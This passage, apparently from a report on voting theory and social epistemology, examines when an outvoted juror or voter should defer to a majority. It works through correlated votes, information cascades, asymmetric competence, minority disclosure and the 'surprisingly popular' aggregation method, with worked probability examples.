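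Hawthorne replies that a society could still build up a useful record by running trial programmes, comparing its results with those of countries that chose differently, and reconsidering policies that seem to be failing. He also thinks people can estimate voters' average competence without measuring individuals, much as a biologist can use the food supply and the harshness of the winter to estimate how fast a moose herd will grow. The clues would be voters' education, the nature of the issue and the quality of the public debate. These might make a dissenter fairly confident that voters are better than chance, but if she is 90% sure of her own answer, she needs to be more than 90% sure of their competence before a large majority should change her mind.

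Hawthorne admits that today's democracies are too factional for his method to work well, because voters and legislators often set aside their own judgment to stay loyal to their side. A record of party-line votes would measure how often the parties were right, which could differ greatly from how often their supporters would be right if they judged for themselves.

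## Votes that are not independent

Voters who follow a party line don't judge independently, but votes can be correlated even when nobody follows or talks to anybody else. A secret ballot stops one voter's choice from causing another's, but it doesn't remove causes that affect both voters.

### Common causes

Jurors hear the same witnesses, and they share a language, concepts and methods that lead them to see a case in similar ways. They also sit in the same room, and if it is hot or noisy, they may all judge worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and explains why they usually make votes positively correlated. If one juror is right, the witnesses were probably honest and the room tolerable, so the others are probably right too.

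Suppose the evidence points towards the truth in nine trials out of ten, and each juror is then right 80% of the time. In the tenth trial a witness lies convincingly, and each juror is right only 20% of the time. Apart from the evidence, nothing connects the jurors. Overall, each juror is right 74% of the time. But if we learn that one juror was right, the chance that a second was right rises to 78%. This happens even if we already know whether the defendant is guilty, so their votes violate the standard model's assumption that votes are independent given the truth.

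### Independence or competence

If two voters don't influence each other, their votes are independent once we condition on everything that influences both, not just on the truth. But the competence assumption can then fail. Among trials with a lying witness, one juror's vote gives no information about another's. Each juror is right only 20% of the time in those trials, so a larger jury is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

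Franz Dietrich identified this tension in 2008. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate it with an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a CCTV recording. Jurors may be right in most trials, but they will rarely be right in trials with such a recording unless they aren't paying attention.

| What we hold fixed | Are the votes independent? | Is each voter right more often than not? |
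|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Plausibly |
| Only the correct answer | No | Plausibly |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Plausibly | Not when the evidence misleads |

Goodin's argument that losing voters should concede requires both assumptions at once. The two don't contradict each other, but in realistic cases no row of the table supports both.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's competence-sensitive jury theorem, from 2013, starts from the bottom row and weakens the demand for competence. It allows some cases in which voters are usually wrong. Its premise is a "tendency to competence": for every amount $\varepsilon$, competence is $1/2+\varepsilon$ at least as often as it is $1/2-\varepsilon$. Competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as competence of 0.3, for example, and 0.55 at least as common as 0.45. All voters still have the same competence in any one case. The theorem's conclusion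 is that a larger group (of odd size) is never less reliable than a smaller one, and that its majority reliability tends to

$$P(\text{competence above }1/2)+\tfrac12\,P(\text{competence exactly }1/2).$$

This limit is below 1 unless voters are better than chance in every case. In the example with the lying witness, one juror is right 74% of the time and the majority of eleven jurors 89%. Adding more jurors brings the majority closer to 90% but never above it.

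Average competence above one half is not enough for this theorem. Suppose that each juror has a 90% chance of being right in two fifths of trials and a 45% chance in the rest. The average is 63%, but the majority of a jury of 101 is right in only 49% of trials, and the majority of a very large jury in 40%. These jurors have no tendency to competence, because their chance of being right is 45% in most trials and never 55%.

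### A ceiling on what votes can show

A thousand residents of a town vote by secret ballot on whether their water is contaminated. Each relies on the same laboratory report, which has a 90% chance of being right, and all thousand vote "contaminated". Another resident, who has not seen the report, has run her own tests, which leave her with odds of 20 to 1 against contamination. Because the votes all depend on one report, the chance that they would all be "contaminated" is 90% if the water is contaminated and 10% if it isn't. Together they multiply the odds of contamination by 9, as a single vote would, whereas a thousand independent votes, each 90% reliable, would multiply them by $9^{1000}$. Her odds against contamination should therefore fall to 20 to 9, which means she should still be 69% sure that the water is clean. More votes based on the same report would not change this.

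Voters who share evidence don't usually all read it the same way. In a model that Dietrich and Christian List published in 2004, the evidence is an imperfect sign of the truth and each vote is an imperfect sign of what the evidence supports. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, applies this model to disputes among philosophers. Let $s$ be the chance that the shared evidence, properly interpreted, supports the right answer, and let $p$ now be the chance that a voter interprets it properly. Writing $x$ for $p/(1-p)$, a margin of $m$ votes multiplies the odds on the majority's answer by

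$$\frac{s\,x^m+(1-s)}{s+(1-s)\,x^m}.$$

As the margin grows, this factor approaches $s/(1-s)$ and never exceeds it. A very large vote shows what the evidence supports, so the remaining doubt is whether the evidence is misleading.

The table compares this with the margin formula. The shared evidence is right 90% of the time and each voter interprets it correctly 60% of the time, so each voter is right 58% of the time overall. The margin formula assumes independent voters with that competence. The last two columns are for someone who started with odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the minority answer, based on separate evidence.

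| Margin against her | Factor if votes were independent | Factor with shared evidence | Her credence if votes were independent | Her credence with shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 91% | 91% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 25 | 7.8 | 44% | 72% |
| 20 | 636 | 8.98 | 3% | 69% |
| 100 | about 10¹⁴ | 9.00 | practically 0% | 69% |

Shared evidence therefore makes a large difference to someone who loses a referendum by thousands of votes, and very little to a juror who loses 7 to 5. A voter who can't tell whether the electorate is competent faces a similar limit, but here the limit comes from the way the votes arise and remains even for a voter who knows every probability exactly.

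She gets this protection only if her odds of 20 to 1 are based on something other than the shared evidence. If she had read the laboratory report herself and put the odds at 20 to 1 against contamination after taking it into account, votes that only repeat the report should not change her odds at all. If the report was hard to interpret, the others' votes could show that she had misread it, and she might have to give up an opinion based only on her reading.

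The ceiling on confidence also limits when a majority may act on its verdict. If the kind of testimony a jury has heard supports the correct verdict nine times in ten, a juror with an even prior can't become more than 90% confident from it, however many colleagues agree. If conviction requires 95% confidence, even a unanimous jury should acquit.

Larger groups can avoid the ceiling if each member brings evidence of her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, which it treats as perhaps the only kind of case in which a huge group could become infallible. Even there, the tests must not share a fault, such as a contaminated batch of reagent. Discussion before a vote, by contrast, spreads existing evidence around. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this usually improves a group's judgment by making each voter more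 competent. But it also gives the voters more sources in common, so an outvoted member who took part has already heard much of the evidence behind the others' votes.

### Agreement that is too good

In 1964 the United States Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised President Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia. Goodin and Estlund give the vote as 98 to 2. The actual count was 88 to 2, which is also about 98% in favour, so their argument still applies. Their method of inferring competence from the result implies that the senators were either about 98% reliable or about 2% reliable. They think politicians are almost never that reliable or that unreliable on the subjects they vote on. The better explanation, they say, is that the senators all relied on the same biased source, "President Johnson's fabrications," and so did not judge independently.

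If 90 senators had judged independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance of two or fewer mistakes would have been about one in a hundred billion. Even at 90%, it would have been less than one in two hundred. So if the two dissenters believed that their colleagues all relied on the administration's account, they had reason to give the 88 votes little more weight than the account itself. Lack of dissent doesn't always indicate a common source, because, as Sasahara and colleagues point out, panels also split less often when questions are easy or when some members are much better judges than others. They treat a shortage of dissent as evidence of dependence only after allowing for both.

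If a common failure produces more agreement than honest judgment does, additional agreement can lower the probability that the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues call this the "paradox of unanimity". *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a police line-up. Drawing on an experiment with staged crimes, it assumes that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It also assumes that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, whether he is guilty or not. The prior probability of guilt is 50%.

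| Witnesses, all identifying the suspect | Guilt, if no line-up is ever biased | Guilt, if 1 in 100 is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 59% |
| 13 | over 99.99% | 52% |

The probability of guilt is highest when three witnesses unanimously identify the suspect, and even then it is below 95%. In a fair line-up, thirteen witnesses would all choose a guilty suspect only about once in 5,000 times, but in a biased line-up they would all choose the suspect about once in four times, guilty or not. Thirteen unanimous identifications therefore mean that the line-up is almost certainly biased, in which case they are not evidence of guilt.

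Gunn and colleagues connect this with an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital cases, could convict only by a majority of at least two, and it acquitted a defendant if all 23 voted to convict. The Talmud's reason is that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new arguments for the defence. The rule also makes statistical sense. Gunn and colleagues borrow an estimate that jurors vote to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, and assume that in biased proceedings each judge votes to convict 95% of the time. If one trial in a hundred is biased, the probability of guilt is about 99% after a vote of 20 to 3, 79% after 22 to 1 and 59% after 23 to 0.

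On such a court, a lone dissenter's vote makes the proceedings look fairer, and so makes the verdict she opposes more credible than a unanimous one. But 22 to 1 is much weaker evidence than 20 to 3, so she has less reason to concede than a dissenter with two allies. The exact figures depend on the rate and strength of the bias, which Gunn and colleagues assume, and real judges discuss the case with each other.

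### Whether a follower's agreement counts

Philosophers who study disagreement have asked whether people who take their belief from someone else add any support to it. Alves and Posselt's review of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, begins with a case of copied homework. Yuri knows that three classmates are equally good at mathematics. Tom and Aegon have one answer and Frajola has another, so the vote seems to be two to one. Then Yuri learns that Aegon copied Tom's answer and would have done so whether it was right or wrong. If each classmate is right 80% of the time, then, leaving aside his own work, Yuri should have given Tom's answer an 80% chance of being right when he thought it had two independent votes. Now he should give it a 50% chance.

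Alvin Goldman stated the general principle in a 2001 article on how a layperson can choose between experts. Once you know that an expert holds a view, a second person's agreement adds support only if it is more probable when the view is true than when it is false. Someone who would agree with the expert in either case adds no support, and neither would a thousand such people. In this report's terms, each of their votes has a likelihood ratio of 1, given the expert's. Philosophers who disagree about much else accept this conclusion. Thomas Kelly, who thinks that people can often hold firm when their peers disagree, remarks that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

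David Coady objected in 2006 that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose two newspapers contradict each other on a factual question, and a thousand people each adopt the answer of the paper they trust. If each person independently has a 55% chance of choosing the paper that is right on this question, their votes satisfy the standard model, although none of them has looked at the facts. If they simply trust the paper their parents read, the count mostly reflects family size. So an outvoted member who dismisses the majority as followers still has to ask how they came to trust their source.

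Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the principle that only independent believers count. She distinguished partial dependence, where a belief rests partly on a shared source, from complete dependence, where it rests on nothing else. Partly dependent believers can still add support. If two specialists read the same new book and each endorses its conclusion, their agreement is better evidence than one endorsement, because each could have noticed a mistake. Lackey argued that even people who rely wholly on a source can add support if they assess it critically and would have rejected it if something had seemed wrong.

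Zach Barnett replied in 2019 that the weight of an agreement depends on whether we should have expected it beforehand. If we could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one of their beliefs alone. On this view Lackey's critical followers do count, but because they might have disagreed, and so were not completely dependent in Barnett's sense.

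Barnett's account makes it easier to see what the followers contribute, but unpredictable agreement isn't always evidence. A follower who tosses a coin to decide whether to copy Tom adds none. Goldman's ratio deals with both cases. If a careful colleague would endorse a correct report 95% of the time and a mistaken one 70% of the time, her endorsement multiplies the odds that the report is correct by about 1.36. Endorsements from ten such colleagues who check it independently multiply the odds by about 21. If all ten use the same faulty method, the factor is much smaller.

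### Cascades

Dependence can also arise among people who each have their own evidence and reason well. Jaksland imagines a group reading a distant sign one at a time and announcing in turn whether its first word is "our" or "out". Suppose each person's eyesight gives the right word 60% of the time, the two words are equally likely beforehand, and everyone hears the earlier answers. The first person reports what she sees. The second does too, even if it contradicts the first answer, since the evidence is then balanced and she may as well trust her eyes. But if the first two people both said "our", the third should say "our" whatever she sees, because two reports outweigh her one observation. Her answer carries no information about the sign, and everyone can work this out. The fourth person and everyone after her are therefore in the same position as the third.

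Economists call this an information cascade. It begins as soon as one answer leads by two, which happens after the second person 52% of the time and after about four people on average. The chance that it settles on the wrong word is the gambler's ruin probability for a lead of two:

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2}.$$

The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is 31% when $p$ is 0.6 and 15.5% when it is 0.7, no matter how many people join later. If a thousand people each wrote down what they saw before hearing anyone else, the majority would almost never be wrong.

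Someone who hears 998 people say "our" but sees "out" herself should therefore count a margin of two, not 998. If her eyesight is only as good as theirs, "our" is still 60% likely after she counts her own vote, and the same reasoning led everyone before her to go along. But slightly better eyesight is enough to justify dissent. If she is right 70% of the time, she should think "out" slightly more likely, at 51%. If she says so, she also gives the people after her the first new information about the sign since the cascade began.

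Real people may start cascades where perfectly rational ones would not. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck had subjects decide in sequence whether to invest. Each subject saw a private signal and the number of earlier investments, but not how many people had declined or her own place in the sequence. There are no cascades against investing in the game's equilibrium, but the subjects produced them anyway, ignoring their own signals and declining to invest.

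### Moderate dependence

Most groups fall somewhere between full independence and a cascade. In 2016 Kelly used the margin formula to argue that numbers matter in philosophy: if 50 people who are each right 60% of the time divide 30 to 20, the majority is more than 98% likely to be right. Brandon Carey and Jonathan Matheson had argued in 2012 that philosophers who attended the same schools and had the same teachers tend to agree for that reason, so their combined opinions count for less, though neither Kelly nor Carey and Matheson estimated how much less.

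Jaksland does so with a bound that Krishna Ladha published in 1992. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the share of voters who interpret the evidence properly. If their average competence at this is $p$, the chance that a majority of them does so is at least

$$\frac{(p-\frac12)^2}{\sigma^2+(p-\frac12)^2}.$$

If the votes are independent, the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so the bound approaches 1. If every pair of votes has a positive correlation $c$, the variance never falls below $c\,p(1-p)$, so the bound levels off below 1.

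For a realistic case, Jaksland takes a survey of 931 philosophers, of whom 75% accepted or leaned towards scientific realism. He assumes that the philosophical evidence points the right way 85% of the time and that each philosopher interprets it properly 78.5% of the time, which makes each right about 70% of the time. If the correlation between their interpretations is 0.1, the share of proper interpretations varies as much as it would among ten independent philosophers. The probability that a majority interprets the evidence properly is then at least 83%. This lower bound falls to the individual's 78.5% at a correlation of about 0.13, and to 71% at 0.2.

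These are guarantees for the worst possible pattern of dependence, and the true figures could be much higher. The majority of nine independent voters, each with a competence of 78.5%, is right 97% of the time. But the guarantee is modest even when the correlation is only 0.1. After allowing for misleading evidence, the majority has at least a 73% chance of being right, compared with 70% for one philosopher. Someone with an even prior who learned only which side most philosophers took could safely give that side a probability of 73%. The ceiling of 85% applies however the votes are correlated. Jaksland says his argument isn't meant to show that those in the minority must change their view. He also notes that nobody has published estimates of philosophers' competence or the average correlation between them. The correlation, at least, should be fairly easy to estimate by asking many philosophers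 many questions and recording how often they agree.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who learn that others share a source often fail to allow for it. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid subjects to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. In one version, subjects saw four independent signals and could average them. In the other, they saw the first signal and three reports, each of which averaged the first signal with one of the others. Both versions contained the same information, but subjects in the second had to work out the three hidden signals before averaging.

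Suppose the first signal is 600 and the other three are each 1,000. The right estimate is 900. Each of the three reports averages the first signal with one of the others, so all three are 800. Someone who treats the first signal and the reports as independent averages 600, 800, 800 and 800 and gets 750, which gives the first signal five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. Enke and Zimmermann score each subject from 0, for a correct estimate, to 1, for complete neglect of the correlation. With 47 subjects in each group, the median score was 0.68 for correlated signals and 0.05 for independent ones. A subject who scored 0.68 would estimate about 798 in this example. Higher stakes made little difference, with a median of 0.65. But when the experimenters simplified the task, the median with correlated signals fell to 0.00, so many people seem able to correct for a shared source if they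 can keep track of it.

Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2020), in *Too Good to be True*, designed a harder test, in which unanimous draws can be evidence against the colour they show. Subjects have to guess whether an urn is red or blue after seeing three draws, each of which matches the urn's colour 60% of the time. If the urn is red, however, there is a 50% chance that all three draws come out blue regardless. Three blue draws therefore make blue only 29% likely, compared with 77% if the draws were always independent, so someone who neglects the correlation will bet on blue and usually lose. The published account of the experiment, *Too Good to Be True* (2026), reports that participants generally performed poorly, and that groups did little better or worse than individuals.

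## When a minority's votes carry more evidence

Goodin's argument assumes that a vote for an answer is as strong a piece of evidence as a vote against it. If that is false, a minority's votes can provide stronger evidence than the majority's, even when all the judges are equally competent and judge independently.

### One sighting against two blanks

Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, imagines an island whose fishermen want to know whether there are sharks in the water. Everyone knows that the chance of sharks is 10%. Three lookouts stand on three hills with equally good views. If there are sharks, each lookout has a 5% chance of seeing a fin, independently of the others. If there are none, nobody sees a fin. One day one lookout sees a fin and the other two see nothing. The majority says "no sharks", but there must be sharks, because otherwise nobody would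 have seen a fin.

The other two lookouts gave the best answer they could when they said "no sharks", but seeing an empty sea had lowered the chance of sharks only from 10% to 9.5%. Almost all of their confidence came from the low prior, which the third lookout shared, so counting their answers as two votes against her counts that prior twice.

The example still works if sightings can be wrong. Suppose that when there are no sharks, each lookout has a one in a thousand chance of mistaking a wave for a fin. A sighting then multiplies the odds of sharks by 0.05/0.001, or 50, and a report of nothing multiplies them by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951. One sighting and two reports of nothing multiply the odds by about 45, from 1:9 to about 5:1, so the probability of sharks is 83%. The lone lookout should still think sharks more likely than not if 34 others saw nothing, but not if 35 did.

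Adding more lookouts would not correct the majority's mistake. If a thousand people watched a sea with sharks in it, about 50 would see a fin and 950 would not, so the majority would almost always be wrong. Yet 14 sightings among the thousand would be enough to make sharks 95% likely.

### Lahno's general result

The weights in Shapley and Grofman's rule depend on who casts a vote. Lahno's lookouts are equally competent, and the weight of a vote depends on which answer it supports. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a judge says "yes" when "yes" is true, and $q_2$ the chance that she says "no" when "no" is true. After $n$ votes for "yes" and $n+1$ for "no", the odds on "yes" are

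$$\text{prior odds}\times\frac{1-q_1}{q_2}\times\left(\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{q_2(1-q_2)}\right)^{n}.$$

The expression in the large brackets is the combined effect of one "yes" and one "no". In the standard model, opposing votes cancel, so it equals 1. Lahno says that "yes" has more weight than "no" if the pair makes "yes" more probable than it was before, that is, if the expression is above 1. He proves that, as long as a "yes" vote is evidence for "yes", this happens exactly when $q_1$ is less than $q_2$. Judges who seldom say "yes" by mistake give strong evidence when they say "yes" and weak evidence when they say "no".

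If the bracketed expression is above 1, its $n$th power grows without limit. This gives Lahno's main result that, for any nonzero prior $q_1$, there is some $n$ at which $n$ votes for the weightier answer outweigh $n+1$ votes against it. A smaller prior requires a larger $n$. In the lookout example, one vote is enough to outweigh two. Lahno concludes that no fixed ratio of "yes" to "no" votes can serve as a general rule for what to believe.

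### When both kinds of judgment beat chance

The lookouts break two assumptions of the standard jury model, because their competence is asymmetrical and, when there are sharks, far below one half. List shows that asymmetry alone is enough for a minority's votes to carry more evidence than the majority's. He lets $p_1$, the chance that a juror recognises guilt, differ from $p_0$, the chance that she recognises innocence, but keeps both above one half.

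Take the juror who voted "innocent" and lost 7 to 5. Suppose each juror votes correctly in 80% of cases where the defendant is guilty and 60% of cases where he is innocent. A "guilty" vote multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.4, or 2. An "innocent" vote multiplies the odds of innocence by 0.6/0.2, or 3. The seven "guilty" votes therefore multiply the odds of guilt by 128, and the five "innocent" votes multiply the odds of innocence by 243. With an even prior, the defendant is 65.5% likely to be innocent, so the juror should keep her answer even though she is no better a judge than the others.

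List's general formula for the likelihood ratio, with a margin of $m$ votes for guilt and $k$ votes for innocence, is

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{m}\left(\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{p_0(1-p_0)}\right)^{k}.$$

Lahno's contest of $n$ votes against $n+1$ is the case where $m$ is −1. When $p_1$ and $p_0$ are equal, the second factor equals 1, which leaves the ordinary margin formula. Otherwise, group size matters. If jurors are better at recognising innocence than guilt, a fixed margin for guilt becomes conclusive evidence of guilt as the jury grows. If they are better at recognising guilt, the same margin eventually becomes conclusive evidence of innocence. The table gives the probability of guilt from an even prior when the margin for guilt is two.

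| Votes for and against guilt | Right on 60% of the guilty, 80% of the innocent | Right on 70% of both | Right on 80% of the guilty, 60% of the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| 4 to 2 | 95% | 84% | 64% |
| 7 to 5 | 98.6% | 84% | 34.5% |
| 51 to 49 | over 99.99% | 84% | under 0.01% |

The asymmetry that supports a dissenter on one side gives a dissenter on the other side more reason to doubt her own verdict. If the jurors were better at recognising innocence, the juror who lost 7 to 5 would have to be almost certain that she was wrong.

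As long as both chances are above one half, the protection matters mainly in small groups. List points out that Condorcet's theorem still holds, so a large majority will nearly always be right. With the figures in the last column, a very large jury would give about 80% of its votes to "guilty" if the defendant were guilty and about 40% if he were not. A "guilty" vote between 50% and 61%, where the minority has the better evidence, would almost never occur. A jury of twelve would vote exactly 7 to 5 to convict an innocent defendant about one time in ten. A large electorate can be reliably wrong only if one of the two chances falls below one half, as it does for the lookouts.

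### When dissenters disclose what they know

A minority may also know facts that the majority doesn't. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) studies what happens when the minority shares them.

In their model, a fixed set of evidence items bears on a choice between two answers, and the right answer is the one that more items support. Each person starts with a random selection of items and votes for the answer that most of her items support. After the vote, everyone on the losing side discloses all the evidence she has for her answer. People in the majority see nothing to correct, so they disclose nothing. Everyone adds the new items to her own and votes again, and this continues until nobody has anything new to disclose.

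Bauer and Haret's example has nine items of evidence, five for answer A and four for answer B, so A is right. Three people draw three items each. Two vote for A and one for B. The dissenter discloses her two items for B. Each of the others had two items for A and one for B, so each now has two for A and three for B. They switch, and the group unanimously adopts the wrong answer. Nobody dissents any more, so the evidence for A stays undisclosed.

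The first vote in this example would meet the conditions of Condorcet's theorem. A voter who draws three of the nine items at random has a 59.5% chance of voting for A, independently of the other voters, so a large group's first vote would almost certainly be right. But one round of disclosure would make the group unanimously wrong, because its dissenters would together hold all four items for B, and nobody could have started with more than three for A.

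Whether the group recovers depends on how much evidence each person starts with. Let $T$ be the total number of items, $W$ the number that support the wrong answer, and $j$ the number that each person draws, which must be odd to prevent ties. Bauer and Haret prove the following for groups that grow without limit:

- If $j\le W$, the first vote is right, but the group then adopts the wrong answer and keeps it.
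- If $W<j<T(W-1)/(T-W)$, the majority switches to the wrong answer after the first round, but returns to the right one after the second.
- If $j>T(W+1)/(T-W)$, the majority is right throughout.

In the middle case, a few people started with so many items for the right answer that they still favour it after hearing all the evidence for the wrong one. They are now the dissenters, so they disclose their evidence. In a large group, they collectively hold every item for the right answer, so everyone then knows all the evidence and can see which answer has more support. For 100 items, 40 of which support the wrong answer, the results are as follows.

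| Items each person draws | First vote | After one round | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 39 | right | unanimously wrong | wrong |
| 41 to 63 | right | mostly wrong | right |
| 69 to 79 | right | right | right |
| 81 or more | unanimously right | no disclosure needed | right |

The theorem does not determine the outcome for draws of 65 and 67. Bauer and Haret concede that the first row may be the most realistic, since few people look at two fifths of all the relevant evidence before forming an opinion. They also leave out strategic behaviour and the possibility of rejecting a piece of evidence.

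The model also assumes that people count items and never treat the vote as evidence, a simplification that matters more for an outvoted member. If members knew how the items had been drawn, they could infer the right answer from a clear first-ballot majority in a large group, and the dissenters ought to concede before any discussion. Those who still hold out after the first round, however, are right to persist and explain why. The members of the majority have all just heard the same 40 items, so the majority's votes are no longer independent, and each holdout has at least 41 items supporting her own answer.

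Bauer and Haret also ran simulations in which people were more likely to find some items than others. When each person drew few items and all items were equally easy to find, groups almost always reached the wrong answer. They did much better when evidence for the right answer was somewhat harder to find. The right answer's supporters then began as a minority, so they were the ones who disclosed their evidence, and they usually persuaded everyone in the first round.

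### Answers that are more popular than people predict

Disclosure isn't always possible, and in a large electorate nobody can question every voter. But people who know something unusual often know that it is unusual. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to find correct minorities. They ask each person for her answer and her prediction of how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that wins more votes than people predicted.

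One question Prelec and colleagues ask is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. A minority says no, and many of them probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. They model this with voters who know how people would vote in each of two possible worlds but not which world they live in. In the model, 20 people in 21 would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two in three would say yes if it weren't. Each voter starts with a credence of 7/12 that Philadelphia is the capital and then treats her own answer as evidence.

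By Bayes' rule, a "yes" voter should be 2/3 sure of her answer. She predicts the vote by averaging the yes share in the two worlds, weighted by how likely she thinks each world is, which gives 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 86% for yes. A "no" voter should be 5/6 sure of her answer, and she predicts 71% for yes. Since two thirds of people vote yes, the average prediction is 81% for yes. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, with 33% of the vote instead of the predicted 19%.

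The method works because each prediction is a weighted average of the vote in the actual world and the vote in the other possible world. The true answer gets more votes in the actual world than it would in the other, so its share must exceed any such average.

Asking people how confident they are would not achieve the same result. Prelec and colleagues show this by modeling a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

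| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

Votes and confidence are identical for the two questions, so no rule that uses only those can get both right.

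The Philadelphia question has the same structure as the shark example. A "yes" multiplies the odds on yes by only 10/7, because most people would say "yes" whichever answer was correct, while a "no" divides them by 7. Someone who knew those figures could work out from the count alone that the minority was right. Even the ideal "yes" voters should switch to "no" when they hear that only two thirds agreed with them. The predictions are useful to someone who doesn't know the figures.

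### How well the method works

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split almost evenly, so the method rarely chose a different answer from the majority.

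An ordinary vote on art prices can go wrong because people who know that expensive works are rare hesitate to call any particular work expensive, and the vote counts that shared caution once for each voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

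McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, turned the idea into a model that gives a probability for each answer and allows for errors in people's predictions. On the same 490 items, it made 27% fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement depended on the predictions, since without them the model's conclusions were almost identical to a majority vote's.

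Results for future events have been weaker. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the method to the 256 games of an American football season, using participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. A later corrigendum reduced the number of correct predictions from 174 to 170, which Lee and colleagues put slightly below simple majority forecasts. In one game, the method chose the Cleveland Browns over the Pittsburgh Steelers because 22% of participants backed the Browns, while the average prediction of that share was 20%. The Browns lost. A two-point gap could easily result from poor guesses about other people's opinions.

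Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies.

| People and events | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Best fifth on a knowledge test, same games | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| All participants, 110 US election races | 79.1% | 80.0% |
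| High scorers on a knowledge test, same races | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball enthusiasts, 465 games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method helped a little with knowledgeable people and not reliably with others. That makes sense if the advantage comes from a minority that knows something, because some people know the capital of Pennsylvania but nobody knows who will win next Sunday. Prelec and colleagues say the method can find only the answer that best fits the available evidence, so it can't correct for evidence that misleads everyone.

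The surprisingly popular method has other limits. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives an example with three possible answers in which the method picks a false one, even though everybody reasons perfectly. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that the method did worse than a majority vote at combining the answers of language models.

An outvoted member can therefore take some encouragement from losing by much less than people expected, if those expectations were well founded. A narrow loss is not enough, because if everyone had predicted an even split and she lost 55 to 45, the majority's answer would be the surprisingly popular one.

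### What a "no" means

An outvoted member can judge whether her side has the better evidence by asking whether the others would have seen what she saw if it was really there. Suppose the lookouts had telescopes good enough that each would see a fin 95% of the time when there were sharks, and that false sightings were still one in a thousand. A single sighting would multiply the odds of sharks by 950, but each blank would divide them by about 20. One sighting and two blanks would leave the probability of sharks at 21%, compared with 83% in the earlier example, so the lone lookout would probably have seen a wave.

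She should also ask whether a "no" means that the judge found evidence against the claim or only too little evidence for it. Suppose jurors apply the standard of reasonable doubt, and each votes to convict half of guilty defendants and one in fifty innocent ones. Each "guilty" vote then multiplies the odds of guilt by 25, while each "not guilty" vote only roughly halves them. If such a jury votes 9 to 3 to acquit, someone who started at even odds should still be 97% sure the defendant is guilty. The three dissenting jurors can accept that the case wasn't proved to the others' satisfaction and still believe he is guilty.

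A vote doesn't show the reason behind it, so an outvoted member should ask the others for their reasons when she can. Suppose a juror voted "innocent" because of the time printed on a shop receipt. If the others missed the receipt, their votes provide little evidence about it, and she has good reason to show it to them. If they noticed it and knew that the till's clock was an hour fast, they have already taken account of her evidence and of a fact she lacked. She should also ask what else they noticed, because in Bauer and Haret's nine-item example the group reaches the wrong decision when only the dissenter discloses her evidence.

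## Whether the outvoted member may rely on her own reasoning

The outvoted member may hear the others' reasons and still find her own more convincing. In the standard jury model this makes no difference, because her judgment counts as one signal that is right with probability $p$, whatever reasoning led to it. Some philosophers think she may give her own judgment more weight, since she has worked through the question herself and may know only the others' conclusions. Whether they are right depends on what evidence her reasoning provides beyond her verdict.

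### Where the double counting occurs

Let $S$ stand for everything the juror took in about the case, including how the witnesses struck her, and let $R$ be the verdict she drew from it. Someone who knew both would multiply the odds of guilt by

$$\frac{P(S\mid G)}{P(S\mid \text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(R\mid S,G)}{P(R\mid S,\text{not }G)}.$$

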